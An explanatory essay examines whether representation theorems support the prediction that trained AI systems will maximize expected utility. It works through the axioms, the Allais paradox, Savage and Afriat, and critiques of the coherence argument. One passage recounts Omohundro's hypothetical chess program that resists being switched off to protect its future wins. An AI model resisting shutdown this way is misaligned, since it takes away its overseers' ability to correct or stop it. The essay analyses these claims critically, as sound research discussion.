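# Why representation theorems do not predict that trained systems will maximize expected utility

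## What are the three claims, and how were they joined into a prediction about AI?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s, and economists built their model of the rational agent on it. From about 2007, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence began to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, will come to choose as the theory prescribes. They argued that a system that chooses in any other way can lose things it values and get nothing in return. This argument, known as the coherence argument, combines a mathematical theorem, a claim about trades, and a hypothesis about how AI systems develop, each of which needs a different kind of support.

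### The vocabulary

Maya is planning her Saturday. She likes a hike in dry weather best, a visit to the museum next, and a hike in the rain least. A preference relation records such rankings. It lists which options she weakly prefers to which others, and she weakly prefers one option to another if she likes it at least as much. Economists usually read the relation as a record of how she would choose between the options. The forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, so if Maya chooses to hike, she is choosing a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) with a 70% chance of a dry hike and a 30% chance of a wet one.

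A utility function attaches a number to each outcome. Say that for Maya the dry hike gets 10, the museum 6 and the wet hike 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

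where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given that the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Hiking comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which beats the museum's 6. If the chance of rain rises to 50%, hiking drops to 5 and the museum wins. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, since doubling all the numbers or adding 5 to each changes none of her choices. The relative sizes of the gaps do matter: with the museum at 8, she would stay in town even at a 30% chance of rain.

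Now suppose Maya already holds a museum ticket. She pays £2 to exchange it for a seat on the coach to the hills and then, with the forecast unchanged, pays another £2 to change back. She has the ticket she started with and £4 less. Keeping the ticket would have left her better off in one respect she cares about and worse off in none, so her plan was a dominated strategy. If she had instead gone on the hike and got soaked, her plan would have turned out badly, but it wouldn't have been dominated, because choosing the museum would have meant giving up the chance of a dry hike.

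Maya has never written down a 10, a 6 or a 0, which points to an ambiguity in the phrase "maximizes expected utility". The phrase can describe a procedure. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it as assigning values to outcomes and probabilities to the results of each action, then always taking the action with the highest average value. The phrase can also mean only that an agent's choices match the ones this procedure would give, whatever goes on inside the agent.

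Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), illustrates the second meaning with Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his spending will fit a single price per life, setting aside purchases too large for the remaining budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and meets none in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. He may have neither figure in mind, and may even find it taboo to price a life, and just move money around until he sees no way to save anyone else. Robert still acts as if he had a price, and the coherence argument in its basic form reaches only this kind of "as if" conclusion about AI.

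### A theorem, an argument and a hypothesis

Stated one at a time, the claims are:

1. An agent acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity).
2. An agent whose preferences break one of these axioms would accept a series of trades that together leave it with a sure loss.
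3. The processes that produce advanced AI, such as training, competition and self-modification, remove preferences that expose a system to such losses.

Claim 1 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It holds for people, firms and imaginary agents, and we can know this without observing any of them. The theorem does not establish which agents satisfy its axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that it also contains nothing about dominated strategies or exploitation.

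Claim 2 is an argument about what trades an agent would accept. Getting from what Maya prefers to what she would pay for requires assumptions about how she acts on her preferences when offers come one after another, and about whether she plans ahead. Thornley therefore denies that conclusions of this kind are theorems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that every theorem has assumptions, and gave a small theorem as an example: if an agent has a fixed price for every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches that ends where it began can extract money from it, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an agent can avoid circular preferences and still fail to maximize expected utility. They eventually agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from the absence of dominated strategies alone, but still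 disagreed about whether earlier writers had claimed that one does.

Claim 3 is an empirical hypothesis about a process, so evidence about real training runs, markets and animals can bear on it, unlike claim 1. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early analysis of the argument, points out that even if every agent that fails to maximize expected utility is exploitable, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. AI Impacts lists the further conditions this would require. The system must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the flaw a priority. The prospect of loss must also move the system toward coherence, and the system must be in a position to change its own preferences. An outside party with power over the system, such as its developer, could play the same role.

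### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, put the three claims together. He gave the mathematics in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and the reasoning in a talk that September, printed as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He predicted that an AI that can rewrite itself would come to resemble the rational agent of economics textbooks, which he thought was a poor description of human beings and a much better one of AI.

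Omohundro thought it was hard to argue directly that a system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms. It is a stronger argument, he said, that disobeying them will leave the system worse off. So he rebuilt the theory around what he called vulnerabilities, which are anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving around the bay, wasting fuel and time. Other vulnerabilities involve gambles, either with known odds, as in roulette, or with odds that each bettor has to estimate, as in a horse race. In the second case, a bookmaker can offer bets that the agent willingly takes and loses on however the event turns out. Omohundro concluded that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic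 agent.

In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro presented the expected utility theorem as the result that any agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or else be open to exploitation. This version of the theorem makes claim 2 part of claim 1.

He supported claim 3 by contrasting evolution with foresight. In the 2007 talk he described a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection had never removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. In the 2008 talk he said that markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would examine its own structure for every possible vulnerability, including those no rival had yet found, and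 would have an incentive to remove them all.

Omohundro qualified this claim. He wrote that the incentive holds "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) describes systems that strive to approximate rational economic behaviour, and defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro called acting rationally with limited computation the central practical question, and thought a fully rational system unlikely in practice. He also noticed that the theorem requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable, which is the completeness axiom. He briefly defended this requirement by arguing that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes, and then "It has to make a choice!"

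He expected advanced systems to store their preferences as an explicit utility function, rather than merely act as if they had one, because this takes few resources and rules out circular preferences. If designers did not choose that function at the start, he warned, the systems would choose it themselves. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), a later restatement on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, gives human designers a larger role. On this account, the engineers of a missile-defence system will want it to come as close as possible to rational economic behaviour, since lives are at stake, and will build it accordingly. This gave claim 3 a second mechanism, which does not require the system to modify itself.

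### Yudkowsky's view from outside

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, developed the argument on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* starts by adding prices to Omohundro's drive around the bay. An agent pays $50 for each of three taxi rides, from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley, spending $150 to end up where it began. Yudkowsky then argues that any optimization strong and general enough will tend to eliminate this sort of behaviour, provided that a better alternative takes little computation to find. This can happen without anyone objecting to the circle as irrational, because programmers may dislike the waste, reinforcement learning may strengthen a less wasteful policy, or the agent may notice that its money is gone.

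Yudkowsky concludes that humans will be unable to name in advance any large incoherence in an advanced agent, because the agent can also find and fix whatever humans can easily work out. He accepts that some incoherence will remain, since perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real system. For example, an agent may estimate the probability that a mathematical statement A is true, and then the probability that A and a helpful lemma B are both true. Thinking about B may show the agent why A holds, so its second estimate can be higher than its first, although A and B together can never be more probable than A alone.

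The same article lists ways the argument could fail. Training might produce a very capable agent and still leave some particular incoherence in place. Some incoherences may be harmless and so not worth removing. The argument probably does not apply to some of the many possible designs for a mind, and there may be a better alternative to expected utility theory that no one has discovered. Yudkowsky advises that the coherence of advanced agents "should not be a load bearing premise" of a method for building safe AI unless further safeguards back it up.

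One assumption is that powerful agents will have undergone enough optimization. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) treat this separately from the question of what optimization does to an agent. They give two reasons to think the assumption is true, either of which would be sufficient. The practical routes to powerful AI tend to involve strong and general optimization, and powerful agents would apply such optimization to themselves. Yudkowsky put the probability that the assumption is true at 75%.

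By 2017 the emphasis had moved to the mathematics. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines such theorems as results showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be "viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky compares these results to many spotlights shining on one structure, and holds that no rival to expected utility has support from so many directions. Most of the essay consists of small demonstrations. In one, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to exchange mushroom for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps and ends up with mushroom again. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that none of the demonstrations is really a coherence theorem, and that they are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For the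 actual argument he points to the complete class theorem, a result by the statistician Abraham Wald. He ends with a modest forecast that applies so long as humans could not see a sufficiently advanced machine running in circles. The obvious interim answer, he says, is that such a machine would by default look to them, at least approximately, like an expected utility maximizer.

### The argument, premise by premise

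Written out in steps, the argument has three premises and an intermediate conclusion:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not be open to losses of this kind.
3. Therefore advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and will act as if they maximized expected utility.
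4. Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Exploitability is the claim about trades, and the claim about training, competition and self-modification has to establish avoidance. The representation theorem adds no premise about AI. It is used in step 3 to get from "satisfies the axioms" to "acts as if it maximized expected utility". Thornley's version of the argument is shorter because it merges the theorem with exploitability: coherence theorems show that agents who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, and so advanced agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The longer version makes it easier to see which part an objection applies to.

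Even if the argument is sound through step 3, an engineer could not use the three claims to predict what a particular machine will do next. Omohundro reached a prediction by also assuming a specific kind of utility function. For example, a chess program that values the number of games it will win gives a very low rating to any future in which someone has switched it off, so it resists being switched off. The predicted danger depends on this added assumption about what the system values.

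Most of Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's qualifications apply to the avoidance claim, so they also limit the conclusion. If a system removes only the vulnerabilities that are easy to find and harmful to keep, it will act like an expected utility maximizer only to that extent. If "no incoherence" means none that humans can detect, then step 3 describes how the system will look to humans and doesn't settle how it is built.

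## What does a representation theorem prove?

Maya's choices followed from the numbers 10, 6 and 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and proved exactly when numbers like these exist.

### The four axioms

Write $L \succeq M$ when an agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$. If $L \succeq M$ holds and $M \succeq L$ does not, the agent strictly prefers $L$, written $L \succ M$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written $L \sim M$. The expression $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N$ stands for a two-stage lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $\alpha$ and to $N$ otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$ over some finite set of outcomes:

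- Completeness: $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$. The ranking never runs in a circle.
- Independence: for any $\alpha$ above 0 and below 1, the agent likes $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N$ at least as much as $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)N$ exactly when $L \succeq M$. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
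- Continuity: if $L \succeq M \succeq N$, then for some probability $p$, $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$. Some gamble between the better lottery and the worse one is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

This form of continuity comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), and the two-way form of independence comes from Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025).

How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. In the revealed preference theory popular among economists, an agent's preferences are just a record of its choices, so an agent that has to choose satisfies completeness automatically. Omohundro's brief defence of completeness relied on this reading. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, so an agent may lack a preference between two options. It might have no view, for instance,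 on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

Continuity is less doubtful than it looks when one outcome is terrible. Many people think they would not accept any chance of death in return for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a tiny risk of death.

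The theorem is that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes $O$ satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries $L$ and $M$

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{o \in O} L(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o \in O} M(o)\,u(o)$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under $L$. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point: any other function $v$ that represents the same preferences has the form $v = au + b$, with $a$ greater than 0.

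Deriving the axioms from the utility function is easy. Real numbers are totally ordered, so ranking lotteries by expected utility gives complete and transitive preferences. The expected utility of a mixture is $\alpha EU(L) + (1-\alpha)EU(N)$. When $L$ and $M$ are each mixed with $N$ in the same proportion, the $N$ terms cancel in the comparison, so independence holds. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a gamble between $L$ and $N$ changes continuously with $p$, so if $M$ ranks between them, some $p$ gives the gamble the same expected utility as $M$. The harder half of the proof is constructing a utility function from preferences alone.

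### Building the utility function

Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Rome, and Rome to a remote village. Any three descending numbers record this ranking, but the ranking alone doesn't make averages of those numbers meaningful. For example, suppose one pair of options is numbered 2 and 4, and another pair 0 and 5. An even gamble over the first pair averages 3, while one over the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the ranking of the four options but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

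Lotteries supply the missing information about distances. Li illustrates this with the three destinations, assigning a utility of 1 to Paris, the best outcome, and 0 to the village, the worst. The traveller then chooses between Rome for certain and a gamble that gives her Paris with probability $p$ and the village otherwise. She takes the gamble when $p$ is close to 1 and Rome when it is close to 0. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of $p$, and with independence there can be only one such value. If it is 0.7, Rome gets a utility of 0.7.

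That number now predicts choices that she has never faced. A travel agency offers her either a coin flip between Rome and the village, or a 40% chance of Paris and a 60% chance of the village. The expected utilities are

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.35 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.40$$

so she should take the second offer. The axioms explain why. She regards Rome as exactly as good as a 70% chance of Paris, so by independence she can put that gamble in Rome's place inside the coin flip without making the coin flip better or worse. It then amounts to half of a 70% chance, which is a 35% chance of Paris, with the village otherwise. The other offer gives her 40%, and she likes Paris more than the village. (This assumes that she treats a two-stage gamble like a single gamble with the same overall odds.)

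The same substitution works for any number of outcomes. It turns every lottery into a simple gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. This is also why the theorem requires the traveller to have preferences over every gamble at every set of odds, including many gambles that nobody will ever offer.

If we had assigned Paris a utility of 5 and the village a utility of 1, Rome's utility would have been 3.8, which is still 70% of the way from the village to Paris. Two travellers could have the same preferences over every lottery even if one loves Paris and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare one agent's utility with another's.

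### Choices that fit no utility function

In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people depart from expected utility theory. Game Theory 101's *The Allais Paradox* presents an example with four lotteries. Lottery A gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and B gives a 10% chance of $5 million; otherwise both pay nothing. Lottery C pays $1 million for certain. Lottery D gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

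Consider someone who prefers C to D, because a sure million is too good to risk, and B to A, because the odds are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring C to D means that

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u_1$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

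Preferring B to A means that

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u_0$ leaves

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so no utility function fits the pattern. Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* describes the same contradiction using prizes of $24,000 and $27,000. People valuing the second million less than the first doesn't explain the pattern, because a utility function can already include that effect.

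The violated axiom is independence, which is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each lottery:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, C is identical to A and D is identical to B. By independence, anyone who prefers C to D must also prefer A to B.

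Some people defend the pattern by appealing to regret. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million feels worse than winning nothing when nothing was likely anyway. Treating these as two different outcomes removes the contradiction, but it raises the question of how freely one may redescribe outcomes to save the theory. The theorem shows only that the original choices don't maximize the expected value of any function of the money, not that they leave the chooser worse off.

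### Deriving beliefs as well

A lottery's description includes its odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit is given no odds and has to rely on her own beliefs about the weather. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers cases like hers by deriving both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

Savage's agent has preferences over acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella, for example, assigns a wet walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. If you would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than win the same prize when it lands tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. Savage built this idea into six axioms, including a counterpart of independence known as the sure-thing principle. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a single probability function over states,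 and a utility function unique up to unit and zero point, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

This result requires the agent to have even more preferences than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that make no sense. If one outcome is "drinking lemonade in hot weather", the agent must rank an act that produces it in a state where the weather is cold. In addition, the sure-thing principle is plausible only when the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't treat the length of her life as a state, because smoking affects it. Whoever sets up the problem must therefore already know which states the agent believes are independent of her acts, even though the theorem was supposed to reveal her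 beliefs.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids both difficulties by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The desirability of a proposition $p$ is an average over the different ways $p_i$ in which it could be true:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

The probabilities are conditional on $p$, so an act can affect them. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. It pins down the probability and desirability functions much less than Savage's theorem pins down probability and utility. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Unless the preferences are unbounded, the desirability function also isn't unique up to the choice of unit and zero point.

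### Testing a finite record of purchases

Nobody can observe preferences over infinitely many lotteries or acts, so for real data economists use theorems about finite records of choice. The best known is Afriat's theorem, which *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes as a test for AI systems.

The data are a shopper's purchases at known prices. If she bought one basket when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she weakly prefers the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if basket $x$ is revealed preferred to basket $y$, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, then she never bought $y$ at prices where $x$ cost strictly less.

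Suppose that apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper buys two apples and one pear for £5 when she could have bought one apple and two pears for £4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and two pears for £5 when two apples and one pear would have cost £4. Each week she chose the more expensive basket, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other and her purchases break the axiom. If she had bought the cheaper basket each week, her purchases would have satisfied the axiom, because the other basket would have cost more than the £4 she spent.

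Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if there is a continuous utility function, on which more is better and extra units add less and less, that makes every purchase the best affordable one. We can check whether such a function exists by solving a finite system of linear inequalities. The test involves no probabilities, so passing it is evidence that the shopper maximizes utility, which is weaker than maximizing expected utility. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito later found a corresponding condition for investments whose returns depend on uncertain events, which does characterize expected utility with the investor's own probabilities.

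### What the theorems leave out

All these results connect one description of an agent's preferences or choices to another. As Thornley pointed out, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about exploitation. The traveller who took the coin flip over the 40% chance of Paris would break an axiom, but the theorem gives no reason to think she would end up poorer. Two related theorems do start from avoiding loss. Bruno de Finetti's is about betting odds that no Dutch book can exploit, and Wald's complete class theorem is about statistical decision rules that no other rule dominates. Both take the stakes as given, so neither derives a utility function.

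The theorems also do not address how an agent came to have its preferences. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) therefore adds two separate reasons to expect agents that fit the von Neumann-Morgenstern result. Competition may select against exploitable agents, and developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward.

The theorem also doesn't identify the mechanism inside the agent, just as it didn't in the case of Robert's hospital budget. The traveller's choices could come from a lookup table, a set of habits or a calculation of averages.

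The axioms also place no limit on what the agent wants. A traveller who likes the village best and Paris least can satisfy all four. This is why Andrews warns that a model could pass every test of rationality and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Does the utility function describe anything real?

Many philosophers have hoped that representation theorems would do more than show that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents the view that these theorems provide the most compelling arguments that rational choices maximize expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) reply that showing an agent can be represented as a maximizer falls far short of showing that it is one. For example, one could represent a cash machine as a tireless human teller.

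In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan will endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem depends only on his preferences, so it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he believes and desires.

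The objection that no real mind could work like this adds the premise that when preferences fit a unique probability function and utility function, those functions describe what the agent believes and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise Representation Accuracy and argue that it is no use either as an empirical claim or as a definition. As an empirical claim it lacks support, since people's preferences regularly violate the axioms and psychologists have models that predict human choices better. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. If "utility" is instead defined as whatever number the theorem produces, then every agent that has utilities maximizes them automatically, and advising anyone to do so is pointless. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that the theorems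 don't tie the constructed probabilities to an agent's actual degrees of belief.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda accepted part of this criticism and tried to save the theorems by treating beliefs as less precise. Savage's probability function is unique only among probability functions. Suppose each probability $p$ below 1 is replaced with $1/(1-p) - 2$, so that 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. The new numbers break the laws of probability but keep the same order. An agent with these new numbers would make the same choices if the rule for combining them with its desires were suitably altered. Zynda concluded that only what all such descriptions share is real. On this view, there can be a fact about whether an agent thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not about whether it thinks rain is twice as likely.

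Meacham and Weisberg object that on Zynda's view, it makes no sense to say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. Yet such facts seem to explain behaviour. People choose quickly between two bets when one seems far more likely to win, and hesitate when the chances seem close. This seems a good reason to believe in degrees of confidence, but it comes from psychology and does not depend on the theorem.

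The other response is to stop trying to describe minds. The economists Dekel and Lipman hold that positive economic theory, which studies how people do choose rather than how they should, aims to provide predictions and understanding. For prediction, it may be enough that people choose as if they maximized expected utility. An observer who predicted the injured Holmes's choices from the old utility function would be right every time. Meacham and Weisberg object that the theorem is irrelevant if "as if" conclusions are all anyone wants, since acting as if one maximized expected utility is just another way of satisfying the axioms. They are arguing against attempts to justify expected utility as a standard of rationality, and their objection has less force against using it for prediction. A utility function summarizes preferences very compactly, as when a single number for Rome was enough to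 determine the traveller's choice among endless gambles.

The basic coherence argument, with its "as if" conclusion, can therefore survive most of this dispute. Forecasting what an AI will do is harder, because the observer has to infer the right utility function from limited behaviour. Many utility functions fit any finite set of purchases, and they can give different predictions of what the shopper will buy at next week's prices. When beliefs are unknown too, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down in the middle of a highway may be using a faulty map to try to reach a customer, or an accurate one to try to block traffic. Both explanations fit every flight so far, but they imply different behaviour if someone gives the drone an accurate map.

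## Can any behaviour be described as maximizing utility?

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour can be described as maximizing at least one utility function. If so, someone who knows only that an AI system acts as if it maximized expected utility can't rule out any behaviour, and the informativeness premise of the coherence argument fails.

### A utility function for everything

Call everything that happens from start to finish a history, and let $h^*$ be the history that a system in fact produces. Define

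$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No history has a higher utility than $h^*$, so by this standard the system did as well as it could. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, discusses a robot that does nothing but twitch. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitching and 0 to any others, and every other object in the universe has a utility function of the same kind. The robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, an aim that might lead a machine to guard its power supply. If this robot breaks down on Tuesday, its utility function assigns 1 to a history that includes the breakdown.

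The construction also works for a whole policy. We can give the system 1 point for each action its policy prescribes, and no points from its first departure onward. Suppose the policy is to switch off at step 3, which earns 3 points. Without the cutoff, a system that stayed on at step 3 and then followed the policy for ten more steps would earn 12. With it, that system earns only 2, so following the policy is best. If the policy includes random choices, we can give the point for any action it might take, but then the policy only ties for best.

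This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns a ranking of all lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes. Such a ranking can violate the axioms, as in Allais's example. A record of actions reveals very little of that ranking, and the construction defines its outcomes after the actions are known.

### Fruit with a time stamp

An agent starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The trades have the form of a money pump, and they seem to show that the agent has circular preferences, preferring the banana to the apple, the carrot to the banana, and the apple to the carrot.

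Now add the time to each description. The agent preferred a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. These comparisons involve six different outcomes, none of which appears twice, so they can't form a circle. Suppose the agent gets 1 unit of utility for holding the preferred fruit at each time and loses 0.01 for each penny:

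| Plan | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Pennies paid | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make all three trades | banana (1) | carrot (1) | apple (1) | 3 | 2.97 |
| Stop after two trades | banana (1) | carrot (1) | carrot (0) | 2 | 1.98 |
| Stop after one trade | banana (1) | banana (0) | banana (0) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Keep the apple | apple (0) | apple (0) | apple (1) | 0 | 1.00 |

With time stamps on the outcomes, going round the circle is the agent's best plan. Its preferences no longer violate transitivity, and it no longer suffers a sure loss, because it has lost three pennies for nothing only if the last apple is as good as having held an apple all along. So the exploitability premise also depends on how we describe outcomes. Afriat's test does too, since the shopper who bought the more expensive basket each week failed it only because the economist counted an apple this week and an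 apple next week as the same good.

The time-stamped utility function can't be used to forecast the agent's behaviour. It has no entries for time 4, and these can only be filled in after the agent makes its fourth trade. Fernandez compares this sort of theory to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

### How finely may we describe outcomes?

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, then the coherence argument's conclusion is true of every AI system, but also of every rock. Coarser descriptions give the conclusion content, because behaviour can then violate the axioms, but anyone making the argument has to defend the choice of descriptions. The representation theorem can't justify that choice, since it takes the list of outcomes as given.

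Philosophers first had this argument about people. John Broome imagined a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

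Broome answered that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, which the axioms do not settle. Philip Pettit instead distinguished options by the properties for which the agent desires them, and James Dreier by whether the agent was in fact drawing the fine distinction when choosing. Both proposals avoid judging the agent's values, but they require knowledge of the agent's mind that a record of choices doesn't provide. Completeness would still require Maurice to rank the two ways of staying at home, but nobody can ever offer him a choice between them, so his preferences may contain a circle that no behaviour could reveal.

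Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the problem for Yudkowsky's prediction in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, most of them about hypothetical lotteries, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting what observers will see an agent do over time. To connect the two, Ngo tried defining an outcome as a snapshot of the world at one instant, and then as an entire history. If outcomes are histories, the passenger who pays $50 for each of three taxi rides around the bay may prefer histories that contain round trips. Yudkowsky counts her rides as incoherent, so he presumably means something closer to snapshots, but no theorem requires an agent to care only about snapshots.

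People often care about more than the state of the world at a single moment. One of Ngo's examples is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not be enough to determine whether she has succeeded, because by the last year the evidence of earlier readers may have vanished. Another example, which he credits to Shah, is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be content to play only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

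If outcomes are snapshots of the world, it is also true that no one ever faces exactly the same choice twice. The taxi passenger ends her round trip in the city where she began, but she is older and remembers the journey, so she hasn't returned to the state she left. We usually ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take it as a sign of incoherence, even though the second offer is of an ice cream together with the memory of refusing one. Yet the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory. He concluded that the prediction has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and that the standard coherence arguments no longer support it once we do. He later noted that he had lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the overall argument.

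I would add one more candidate for the source of the descriptions, which is the process that produces the system.

If a company trains a fruit-trading program by scoring its closing stock and cash, the last apple counts the same as the first, and a program that ends three pennies short gets a lower score. This justifies a coarse description for this program, but only because of how the company trains it. If the company instead scored the program on which fruit it held at each hour, that could justify including the time stamps.

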